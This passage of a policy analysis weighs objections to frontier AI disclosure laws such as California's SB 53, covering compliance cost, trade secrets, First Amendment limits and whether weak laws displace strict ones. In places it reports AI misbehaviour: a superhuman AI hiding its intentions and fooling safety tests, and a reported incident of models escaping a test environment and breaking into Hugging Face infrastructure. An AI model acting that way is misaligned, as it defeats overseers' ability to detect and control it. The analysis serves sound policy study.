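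Koh and Sanguanmoo explain that their work differs from Acemoglu and Lensman's mainly in its assumptions about information. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning is public and follows a known process, so the company knows no more than the regulator. The regulator can then work out in advance how beliefs will develop and design a tax or other policy to suit. If the company has private evidence and the regulator does not know what kind, a policy designed for one expected path of beliefs can fail badly on another.

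A very good disclosure law would bring the real world closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions. It would narrow the gap between what developers know and what officials know, which would make milder instruments safer to use. It would not necessarily show how much people will learn from the next generation of models, and AI researchers disagree about that.

The case for a hard limit also has weaknesses. It depends on the company being less cautious than society, and on the government being able to measure development and stop it at the right point. Koh and Sanguanmoo represent a race between companies as a single risk-loving firm and leave international coordination for later work, so they do not answer an optimist who expects a foreign developer to continue past the limit. They also concede that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy. Their result concerns the kind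 of limit, not where to set it. They say regulators can set limits too strictly, as critics say has happened with drug trials, or too loosely, as critics say of AI. An optimist could accept the proof and still set the limit so high that no company would reach it for years.

Drug regulation is the closest existing example of a moving limit. A company tests a new drug on a few people, then on larger groups, and regulators can stop it between phases. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes an extension called adaptive licensing, in which officials approve a drug earlier but only for certain patients, follow those patients through registries and health records, and then revise the license. There is less evidence from other industries. Many countries have "regulatory sandboxes" that let financial companies try out products under relaxed rules. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds that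 these help participating companies, but that there is little evidence on whether they are good policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that some went wrong because regulators began promoting the firms they had admitted. In their model, a subsidy of this kind makes a company slower to stop after bad news.

### Radical optionality

Drug regulators had a limit in place before the evidence arrived. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments hold off on such limits and on heavy rules for AI for now, while building up the information, staff and legal powers needed to regulate it well later. The argument develops the idea of option value.

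The case for rules that change as evidence arrives depends on four assumptions. The first is that AI might bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems would be able to do, or how best to govern them. The third is that a technology with that much military importance will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that governments need years to build the capacity for oversight, so they have to start before they are sure. An optimist who thinks transformative AI is decades away can reject the first assumption, which largely removes the case for urgency. Optimists who expect powerful AI but trust people to manage it could accept all four.

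The first measure is disclosure. Developers would publish what they safely can and report more sensitive matters to the federal government, and auditors would later check both. Winter and Bullock also want wider whistleblower protection, better government testing of models, stronger security against theft, and much more hiring of technical experts. They estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The "radical" part is the public spending. They think a measure is worth paying for if it has even a 5 percent chance of helping with so large a transition and does not slow innovation.

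They favor rules that are easy to update, partly because of SB 1047. That bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature. They also suggest rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs, as one way to stay flexible, but do not say what the events should be.

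Radical optionality meets the learning part of McCray and colleagues' definition well, but does little to ensure that rules change. It would produce a great deal of evidence and train people to understand it, but it contains no scheduled review and would not require any official to respond to a particular finding. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that federal laws are hard to pass. Congress enacted only 27 in 2023. They also decline to recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could use them against its opponents or to punish a company in a contract dispute. This fear is reasonable, but without those powers officials may learn about a danger quickly and then have to wait for Congress to act.

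They accept that preparation may stop being sufficient, and that substantive rules may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. But that moment is hard to recognize early enough. In the example of the quiet years, a company could truthfully report every January that nothing had gone wrong, and its first report of a problem would come after the disaster.

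The outlook is much better if dangerous systems show smaller signs of danger first. Suppose that a dangerous technology also had a 50 percent chance each year of causing a minor accident that revealed the danger. Two years without such an accident would, on that evidence alone, lower the chance of danger from 10 percent to 2.7 percent, which would satisfy the cautious regulator. An accident would warn her. Incident reporting would then be valuable, because without it the company might be the only one to know about the accident.

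Tests can also provide a warning before harm occurs. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Anthropic discovered this before a general release and chose to give the model only to selected organizations. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

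SB 53 goes slightly beyond disclosure alone because it makes companies' safety frameworks binding, and these may contain limits. But the limits change with the company's own evidence and tolerance for risk. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator has to set the limit because the company's greater tolerance for risk is the reason a limit is needed.

A legislature could require disclosure now and add a limit that takes effect later, without going as far as the bills that would let officials block models today. For example, if tests show that a model can carry out a specified kind of attack, the law might bar the developer from releasing it until a regulator agrees that the safeguards are adequate. Companies that never reached the trigger would face little cost beyond the testing, which should appeal to optimists, and pessimists would not have to depend on a quick vote in Congress. Developers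 would have a reason to avoid tests that could lead to restrictions, so someone outside the company would need to run them, much as crash investigators work separately from the aircraft regulator. The two camps would also have to agree beforehand on which results should count, which they can put off under a law that requires only disclosure.

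## The optimists' objection: cost and stricter rules to follow

Many optimists don't trust governments to relax AI rules when no danger appears, and without that trust a disclosure law is harder to support. They think disclosure costs more than its supporters admit, and that officials who start by collecting reports will end up deciding which models companies may release. They therefore dispute the premise that disclosure laws are cheap and easy to repeal.

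### Lawyers and forms

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Martin Casado is a partner, has published a detailed argument about cost. In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault points out that a legally required report is more expensive than a voluntary one because the company faces penalties for errors, so lawyers have to check it. The largest technology companies may employ thousands of lawyers, while a startup may have none. Perault expects disclosure laws to help big companies, hurt small ones, and leave the market more concentrated.

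A fixed compliance cost weighs more on a smaller company. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that meeting California's rules for large developers costs $5 million a year in staff and legal fees. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold and 0.05 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion, but it would be all the revenue of a startup that brings in $5 million.

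But California's SB 53 doesn't put those duties on the startup, only lighter ones, and a small company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford someone to fill in the forms. For large developers, Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. A mandate would add the cost of legal checking, but these companies would do most of the work behind the reports anyway.

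Published estimates can overstate or understate the cost of AI disclosure. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization that favors restraint in regulating AI, cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, but those laws affect businesses of all kinds and don't concern AI disclosure. Winter and Bullock described an abandoned federal reporting rule as requiring an occasional email, which leaves out the work of preparing the email's contents. Still, they report that the AI companies concerned did not object to the basic idea when the government asked for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the government had to keep the information secure.

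Even Perault would accept some kind of mandate. He proposes a fact sheet listing a model's release date, training data cutoff and languages, the company's location, a link to the terms of service and perhaps scores on some standard tests. California requires little more from smaller frontier developers. The main disagreement is over the risk assessments that large developers must summarize, because Perault's fact sheet would not help anyone judge whether a catastrophe is likely.

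### Secrets

Companies also worry about disclosure revealing what makes their models good. In its lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training data law, xAI argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The company said it had spent heavily to find good data and that the state was taking this property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considered the law modest on its face but thought the case worth following for its constitutional arguments.

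In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. The objection might be stronger against a law that required more detail, but legislators can avoid most of the problem by letting companies redact their disclosures, as SB 53 does. Representative Don Beyer, who sponsors a federal disclosure bill, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that he didn't want companies to give away their "secret sauce".

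But companies would redact the very training methods that Daniel Kokotajlo said would most improve his forecasts. A law can have companies send such details to officials in confidence instead, but then the officials have to protect them from thieves and foreign governments. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments can generally do this, and would rather have a federal agency collect the sensitive reports. Until one does, a state that wants to spare companies this risk has to accept less evidence.

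### Fifty states and a falling price

By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills, according to the think tank FREOPP. ICLE argues that compliance costs multiply as states adopt different definitions and procedures. It also complains that a single state can set the rule for the whole country, because developers cannot practically train a different model for each state.

Most of those bills don't concern frontier developers, and the three states that have passed frontier laws copied much of each other's wording. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. The problem would become serious if another state required a different kind of safety framework or defined an incident in a conflicting way. States can prevent this by continuing to copy each other, and Congress could prevent it by passing a federal law,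 although the two camps disagree about whether a federal law should override the states.

Computing thresholds create a problem that develops more slowly. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years and about $3 million in ten. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then cover companies that nobody now considers frontier developers. SB 53's revenue test would still exempt them from the heavier duties, but they would have to file reports on models that were no longer remarkable.

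Casper and colleagues consider this risk "practically negligible" beside the dangers of AI, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That comparison will not persuade an optimist who thinks the dangers are negligible too. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, but an agency that can raise a threshold can usually lower it. They think legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to SB 1047 to reassure startups, after earlier versions had left more to a regulator. A legislature could keep most of the flexibility and most of the reassurance by letting the agency raise the threshold on its own but requiring a vote to lower it. But a cheap, dangerous model might then escape the law until legislators acted.

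### Compelled speech

When an American government makes a company publish something, courts treat this as regulating the company's speech, which the First Amendment protects. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a judge may apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when the government dictates what someone says. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
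- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** is the most lenient. A state can require a "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosure if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

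Courts used to review most disclosures required of businesses under the *Zauderer* standard. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is controversial. Other judges have since treated scientific disputes as controversial too, and struck down warnings about possible cancer risks from acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate. The table shows how the Ninth Circuit and the federal courts below it in California have treated other disclosures.

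| What companies had to disclose | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| That carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines (2019) | Upheld | Factual, and retailers did not have to take sides in a heated political dispute |
| How social media companies moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content (2024) | Blocked | Companies had to discuss politically charged topics in categories the state chose |
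| Risks to children from online services | Blocked | Companies had to give opinions about harmful content |
| Summaries of AI training data (March 2026) | Allowed for now | The information helps customers compare models |
| A company's own greenhouse gas emissions, and those from energy it buys (November 2026) | Allowed for now | Accurate data about the company's operations |
| Emissions by suppliers and customers (November 2026) | Blocked | Concerned other people's conduct |
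| Financial risks from climate change (November 2026) | Blocked | Required predictions and value judgments on a contested subject |

The training data ruling was a cautious win for California. Judge Jesus Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, and thought it too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its free speech claim. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supports California on this point, arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

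The climate decision may matter more for SB 53. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called it a partial victory for the US Chamber of Commerce and the other business groups that had sued. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished records of past emissions from forecasts of future laws, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation. The decision is preliminary, and both sides can still argue the case at trial.

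SB 53 requires both records and forecasts. An incident report mostly describes something that has already happened. A published framework describes a company's own policies, and the judges in the social media case suggested that a state could make companies disclose those. But a summary of catastrophic risk is partly a prediction about a disputed danger. California could argue that the summary, unlike a climate forecast, concerns the safety of the company's own product, but so did the reports on risks to children that the court blocked. Sending the summaries to officials in confidence might not solve the problem, because Perault reads that decision as also limiting what a state can make companies tell the government alone.

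So courts are most likely to strike down the disclosure requirements that bear most directly on the dispute between optimists and pessimists. The more publicly experts argue about catastrophe, the easier it is for a company to call a required statement about it controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie disclosures closely to products. For example, a law could require a developer to publish the results of specified tests without making it estimate the chance of disaster. That would help somewhat, but readers would have to work out what the results implied.

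The Ninth Circuit judges reasoned that if California wanted lower emissions, it could regulate emissions directly and leave companies' speech alone. By the same reasoning, a state that cannot make AI developers discuss their models' dangers may still be able to restrict the models, so this objection could lead to rules that optimists may not like.

### The case for waiting

Some optimists would rather have no new rules for now, however carefully legislators draft them. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argues that the rules governments have developed for computer systems over decades already apply to AI. He thinks governments should add to those rules only for marginal risk, meaning risk that earlier systems didn't pose. They did this for internet worms, which made a country more vulnerable the more it relied on computers. His examples of false alarms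 are OpenAI's GPT-2, which many people called too dangerous to release in 2019, and the deepfakes that were expected to distort the 2024 presidential election.

Casado admits to a bias. Fortune (2024) reported in December that he said a venture capitalist "should not drive the conversation", although he had been driving it over SB 1047. He said he hoped academics and technologists would take over. The seventeen researchers who had called for work on marginal risk that year went on to recommend mandatory disclosure in 2025.

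Casado's essay does not specifically discuss disclosure rules, but his standard is hard to meet without them. Someone has to find out whether a new model adds to the danger, and the developer usually has the best evidence. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless enough, but anyone applying the same reasoning in 2026 would have to account for Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders could not have measured that model's ability to find software flaws before Anthropic disclosed it. Casado could correctly reply that Anthropic did so without any law, but this is a good argument only as long as every developer does the same.

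In comments to the White House science office, ICLE argued that waiting has option value because regulators who act early lose the chance to learn from the market and may impose costs they cannot undo. It added that a bad regulation keeps the force of law, unlike a bad product, which loses its maker customers. ICLE proposed instead that agencies apply existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while they gather evidence, an approach it calls "strategic forbearance".

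Its main example is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. ICLE credits this restraint with helping create an industry of reusable rockets and private space stations. Yet the same act made space tourism companies warn their customers about the risks in writing and disclose their vehicles' safety records. The government also kept its powers to license launches and investigate accidents.

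ICLE's own model of restraint thus included mandatory disclosure. For AI, too, it wants agencies to observe "how developers test systems" and what fails in practice, which they can hardly do if developers keep this information to themselves. The option value argument is strong against design rules and licensing but weak against a reporting duty, because the reports give regulators the knowledge they are waiting for. The comparison with space tourism is also too favorable to AI, because AI failures can be easier to hide than a rocket explosion and can harm people who, unlike the rocket's passengers, never consented to the risk.

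### Paperwork without information

The economist Roland Fryer raised a different problem in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026). A regulator often can't see a company's true costs, motives or daily behavior, and the company takes advantage of this. By that reasoning, a law that makes every developer fill in the same form will produce a lot of paperwork but little information, because each company will write what makes it look careful. The first disclosures under California's training data law are a fair example.

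Fryer also works with companies that gave up hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though, he says, the algorithms chose more on merit than people did without them. This is a drawback of discrimination law and is only weak evidence about safety reports. His point about hidden information applies more widely, and he wants regulators to start from it.

Economists' usual solution is to offer companies a choice of terms that reveals what they know. Suppose a regulator lets each developer either pay $10 million for outside testing or skip the tests and owe $500 million if its model causes a specified kind of accident within a year. A company that privately puts the chance of an accident at 1 percent expects to pay $5 million without testing, so it skips the tests. One that puts the chance at 5 percent would expect to pay $25 million without testing, so it chooses the tests. The regulator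 learns which companies think an accident is more likely without relying on their written statements.

Offering companies a choice of terms works well for moderate harms, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so it will ignore part of the danger when it chooses. A sincerely overconfident company will also skip the tests. The regulator also has to find out whether an accident happened, which requires incident reporting. A choice of terms would therefore work better as an addition to a disclosure law than as a replacement for one.

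### From reports to stricter rules

The slippery slope objection applies even if compliance costs little. A disclosure law gives officials a reason to hire staff, who will look for more to do. It also gives legislators terms to reuse. Once California had defined "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk", New York could borrow the terms, and legislators can use them again in any future licensing bill. The disclosures also create a growing record that regulators and lawyers can search for faults.

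There is some evidence that disclosure laws lead to stricter rules. Illinois took California's approach and added yearly audits within months of SB 53 taking effect. Winter and Bullock, who want to avoid heavy regulation for now, call auditing "the next step". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would have the federal government test models and judge whether each company's safety framework is adequate. It argues that AI safety otherwise depends on promises that developers wrote themselves. Advocates can thus use the weakness of a disclosure law as their main argument for a stronger one. Bui's study of oil refineries provides similar evidence.

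Lawsuits are part of the same worry. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an AI bill partly because companies' impact assessments might become public in litigation. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want courts to be able to use companies' own documents against them. Legislators can choose otherwise, as they did in aviation, where federal law keeps the official crash investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for companies to be frank. A similar rule for AI incident reports would reassure many developers but make it harder for victims to prove their case.

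Casper and colleagues admit that regulation does gradually expand and can harm industry, but they reply that disclosure does not make stricter rules inevitable. If such rules follow, they argue, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers. They think it would be "very precarious" to argue that a democracy needs protection from information about what it consumes.

That is a good answer to someone who trusts the policymakers, but not to an optimist who expects them to misread a harmless test result or use it to justify what they already wanted to do. More evidence can leave such an optimist worse off, even if it would improve their own decisions, because the policymakers are the ones deciding.

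The invented scores used earlier to compare policies can show how much an optimist must distrust officials for the objection to hold. If AI's risks are mild, disclosure scores +2, strict limits −20 and inaction 0. If q is the chance that officials misread the reports and impose strict limits anyway, disclosure's average score in the mild world is 2(1 − q) − 20q, or 2 − 22q. This falls below zero once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. An optimist who is nearly sure that the risks are mild could therefore reasonably oppose disclosure if they saw a one-in-five chance of such a mistake.

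But officials can also overreact when they know very little. If there were a 10 percent chance of strict limits without any disclosure law, inaction would score −2, and disclosure would remain better until q passed about 18 percent. The objection therefore holds only if officials would overreact considerably more often with companies' reports than without them. Casado's false alarms do not settle whether they would. Fears about election deepfakes spread without any mandatory reports, but the alarm over GPT-2 began with OpenAI's own decision to withhold the model, and mandatory risk assessments might well produce more warnings of that kind.

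Governments sometimes withdraw disclosure rules. The federal reporting rule that Winter and Bullock describe was dropped after President Trump revoked the order behind it, and in 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency reduced what many factories had to report. But Winter and Bullock warn that regulation tends to be "stickier" than people expect. ICLE recommends that AI rules expire unless legislators renew them, so supporters of a disclosure law would have to defend it again after a few years.

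An expiry date would deal with the agency and the forms. Careful drafting can limit the cost to small companies, the loss of secrets and the conflicts between states. Those objections therefore restrict what a good law can contain, but they don't defeat the premise that disclosure imposes little burden. The free speech objection could do more damage because it could remove the most relevant evidence. Distrust of officials is harder to answer. Repealing a law does not erase what companies have already disclosed under it, so disclosure is not reversible in the way that matters to an optimist who expects officials to misuse that record.

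## The pessimists' objection: weakness and delay

Many pessimists fear that disclosure won't lead to the stricter rules that optimists worry about, or that those rules will come too late. They think a disclosure law may displace something better, and they give three separate reasons. Dangerous AI systems may arrive before legislators have learned anything from the reports. Published safety documents may convince people that somebody is already handling the risk. And passing a weak law may use up the political will for a strong one.

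### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, holds one of the most pessimistic positions. For most of its history it did technical research on making advanced AI safe, but in 2023 it began to shift towards policy and public communication. Its researchers think that if anyone builds AI far more capable than people using methods similar to today's, the likely result is human extinction.

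In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rated the dangers of each. The ratings are their own judgments.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the means to stop AI development, then halt it worldwide | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build the most powerful AI | High | Low | High | High |
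| Light regulation, with companies in charge | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light regulation is close to the present situation, and a disclosure law would not change that. Barnett and Scher can imagine light regulation ending well if American companies gain a large enough lead to dictate terms to everyone else, if defensive technology keeps pace with new weapons, or if the United States and China watch each other closely while both proceed slowly. But they think these outcomes depend on alignment being fairly easy and on defenses working, and they doubt both. A biological weapon, for instance, looks much easier to make than to defend against.

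In April 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of this work called a global halt the only sufficient response. If a halt is not yet politically possible, it recommends that governments start by building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, argues that partial measures would achieve little. Stopping one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler than it would have been, but he says shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of people, because everyone would still die a little later. This follows if uncontrolled superhuman AI would kill everyone and nobody can learn to control it by trial and error. Pessimists who worry mainly about terrorists or cyberattacks have no reason to accept this argument, since those dangers vary in scale and partial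 measures can prevent some of them.

MIRI instead wants a treaty, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, the treaty would begin with the United States and China and forbid anyone in either country to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. California's SB 53 requires documents only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. Countries would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth very roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. As a last resort, they could attack a site where someone was building superintelligence.

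Under such a treaty, a developer planning a run above 10²² operations would have to report its code, data and computing power to an international body, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run. However, the body would keep the details of its own tests of AI models secret by default. If MIRI had the votes to enact the policy it wants, it would therefore greatly extend reporting duties, but it might have less use for publication duties.

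### Whether the evidence would arrive in time

California's recent history indicates how long it takes to study a problem and pass a law. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom requested an expert study, which was finished on June 17, 2025, according to the California State Senate. SB 53 took effect about 15 months after the veto.

Suppose the state's first public summary of incident reports appears in January 2027 and alarms legislators, who commission another study and pass a strict law just as quickly. The new law would take effect around April 2028. An international agreement would probably take longer, so suppose it takes until December 2031.

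Whether either date is soon enough depends on when dangerous systems arrive. In *The Problem*, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. To turn forecasts like this into odds, suppose that the chance of dangerous systems arriving is the same every month until they do. If someone gives even odds that they will arrive within *m* years, the chance that they arrive during a wait of *t* years is

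1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

Counting from December 2026, this gives the following results.

| Even odds of dangerous systems by | Chance they arrive before the state law | Chance they arrive before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | 37% | 82% |
| December 2031 | 17% | 50% |
| December 2036 | 9% | 29% |
| December 2046 | 5% | 16% |

Someone with the shortest forecast should expect an agreement to come too late, and even waiting for the state law would be a large risk. Someone with the longest forecast has time to read the reports first. The assumption of a constant monthly chance is crude, and it will probably seem to overstate the near-term danger to anyone who thinks AI still has several stages to go through.

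But skipping disclosure would bring a strict law sooner only if the votes for one already existed. Because governments need years to build the capacity for oversight, as Winter and Bullock argue, short AI timelines are a good reason to require disclosure immediately. They are also a good reason not to make every other measure wait for what disclosure reveals.

More seriously, the reports may contain no warning. Yudkowsky argues that a superhuman AI might conceal its intentions until nobody could stop it. Michael Dickens, who supports a ban on superintelligence, writes in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* (2026) that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would be clever enough to fool the tests. He expects even less from incident reports, because there may be no incidents, nobody may notice them, or they may happen too late.

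The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* makes a similar point about that bill, which was stronger than a disclosure law. Aaronson thought such laws would make the most difference if the dangers grew gradually and governments had time to respond. He admitted that the bill might look like "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank" to someone who expects AI to improve itself very suddenly.

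Still, pessimists who expect a sudden catastrophe can't be sure of it. Dickens thinks a weaker system might first do something frightening enough to make governments act, and that safety tests and whistleblower protections would make such an event harder to hide. MIRI also hopes for such a "warning shot", though it would rather not depend on one.

### False reassurance

Hardly anyone who has studied SB 53 thinks it solves the problem. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom himself as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) concludes that the law isn't sufficient for a technology it describes as potentially catastrophic. The worry is that other people may think the problem is solved because they hear only that California has passed an AI safety law and that the companies now publish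 their safety plans.

The plans may not deserve much confidence. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, calls most of them "inadequate, barely better than nothing". Test results can also mislead. Barnett and Scher list ways a company could make a dangerous model look safe, such as putting little effort into drawing out its abilities, giving outside testers a weaker version, or leaving out important results. Some of these would not require any false statements in the published report. Dickens adds that companies may write safety plans with no real commitments if a law binds them to follow those plans.

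A law can also sound broader than it is. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's law on reporting AI safety incidents counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, although most people would probably assume that such a law covered this incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* refers to assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. OpenAI did tell the public and the EU's AI regulators about the incident.

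These examples show that the documents are weak, but not that they reassure anyone. Publication allowed critics to find the weaknesses. Stein-Perlman could judge the safety plans because he could read them. After OpenAI published its tests of whether its o1-preview model could help with biological weapons, an outside analyst concluded that the tests did not show whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. Google, however, released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and until then outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested the model at all.

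People can also feel safe because they have heard nothing, so the fair comparison is between poor documents and no documents. False reassurance seems most likely when a report stays private, or when an official-looking check covers less than people think. The yearly audits in Illinois may give false reassurance because they check compliance, not safety.

### Whether a weak law uses up the will for a strong one

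A pessimist who expects little from disclosure has reason to oppose it if it makes strict limits even slightly less likely. Suppose that strict limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 50 percent to 10, that disclosure alone would cut it to 49, and that legislators have a 20 percent chance of passing strict limits if they don't pass disclosure first. Without disclosure, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50, or 42 percent. If disclosure doesn't change the odds of strict limits, it lowers the overall chance to 41.2 percent. But if it reduces those odds by more than about two percentage points, to below 18 percent, it raises the overall chance of catastrophe.

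For someone who thinks that disclosure alone would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, no amount of displacement could make the law harmful. Even if the law ruled out strict limits completely, the chance would be 40 percent, compared with 42 percent without the law. Pessimists may therefore disagree about displacement because they disagree about how much good the reports would do.

The best-known experiments on displacement concern climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked people to imagine they were policymakers. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton, and the mild one was a "nudge" under which electricity companies would sign households up for renewable energy by default and let them opt out. In the first experiment, half of the 201 participants could pass the tax or do nothing. The others could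 pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second.

| Experiment | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge on offer, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat that stressed the tax's cost | 46% | 38% |
| New experiment that stressed the cost | 45% | 26% |
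| The same, but with a nudge about retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| General public, deciding on one policy and then the other | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, deciding in the same way | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment, deciding in the same way | 70% | 60% |

The retirement result suggests that people were not simply reluctant to pass two policies, since they gave up on the tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem. Considering the tax first did not make them less keen on the nudge. Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Experience did not prevent the effect, which also appeared among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs involving public policy.

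The effect was modest, at 0.3 standard deviations across the climate experiments. The repeat of the first experiment, with twice as many people, found a drop about half as large. That drop was not statistically significant by itself, nor were the drops in the costlier version of the repeat and in the final experiment.

The final experiment also tested two remedies. When the researchers told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 percent. When they instead pointed out that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, support for the tax rose to 73 percent. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge, which stayed at around 80 percent.

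Later research is mixed. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. Participants rated lists of climate measures made up mostly or entirely of either personal actions, such as lifestyle changes, or government policies. Reading about personal actions did not reduce their support for government policies. Unlike in the carbon tax experiments, participants did not have to decide whether to pass a particular tax when a cheaper policy was also available. The paper also cites earlier studies on both sides, including one in which Japanese participants became less willing to support a higher carbon tax after filling in a checklist of their energy-saving habits.

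Raimi's review, *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (2021), found that displacement is often small and that campaigners can avoid it by being honest about how little a mild measure achieves and presenting it as one step towards a larger goal. The reason they give for the measure also matters, since asking people to save energy to protect the environment can increase support for climate policy, while asking them to do so to save money can reduce it.

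Like the nudge, a disclosure law is an inexpensive response to a problem that also has expensive ones. But the participants, mostly members of the public, were making hypothetical choices, and Hagmann and his colleagues acknowledge that real lawmaking may work differently. The carbon tax would also have cost the participants money, whereas voters may expect AI companies to bear the cost of strict limits. The experiments make displacement plausible, but they can't show whether it would exceed a threshold as low as two percentage points.

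Some disclosure laws have been followed by stronger regulation, while others have delayed it. In 1906 Congress required medicine labels to declare ingredients such as morphine and alcohol, and in 1938 it required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The second law came 32 years after the first, and only after a liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. Cigarette warnings are a better example for the pessimists. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule requiring strong warnings on packs and in advertisements. A year later Congress replaced it with a milder warning on packs alone, and barred regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969.

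Dickens also found examples of both kinds, but thought they settled little. When a strong law follows a weak one, the weak law may have helped, or a change in public attitudes may have produced both. He also looked at research on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. The most rigorous work he found, a 1983 review of many studies, had mixed results.

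The cigarette law displaced something better mainly because Congress wrote it to do so. Nothing in SB 53 stops California from passing a stricter law later. But a federal disclosure law that overrode the states could block stricter state laws even if the public wanted them. ARI calls SB 53 a first step towards transparency but opposes making it the federal standard, partly because the law does not provide for anyone to verify what companies report.

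### Backing disclosure while asking for more

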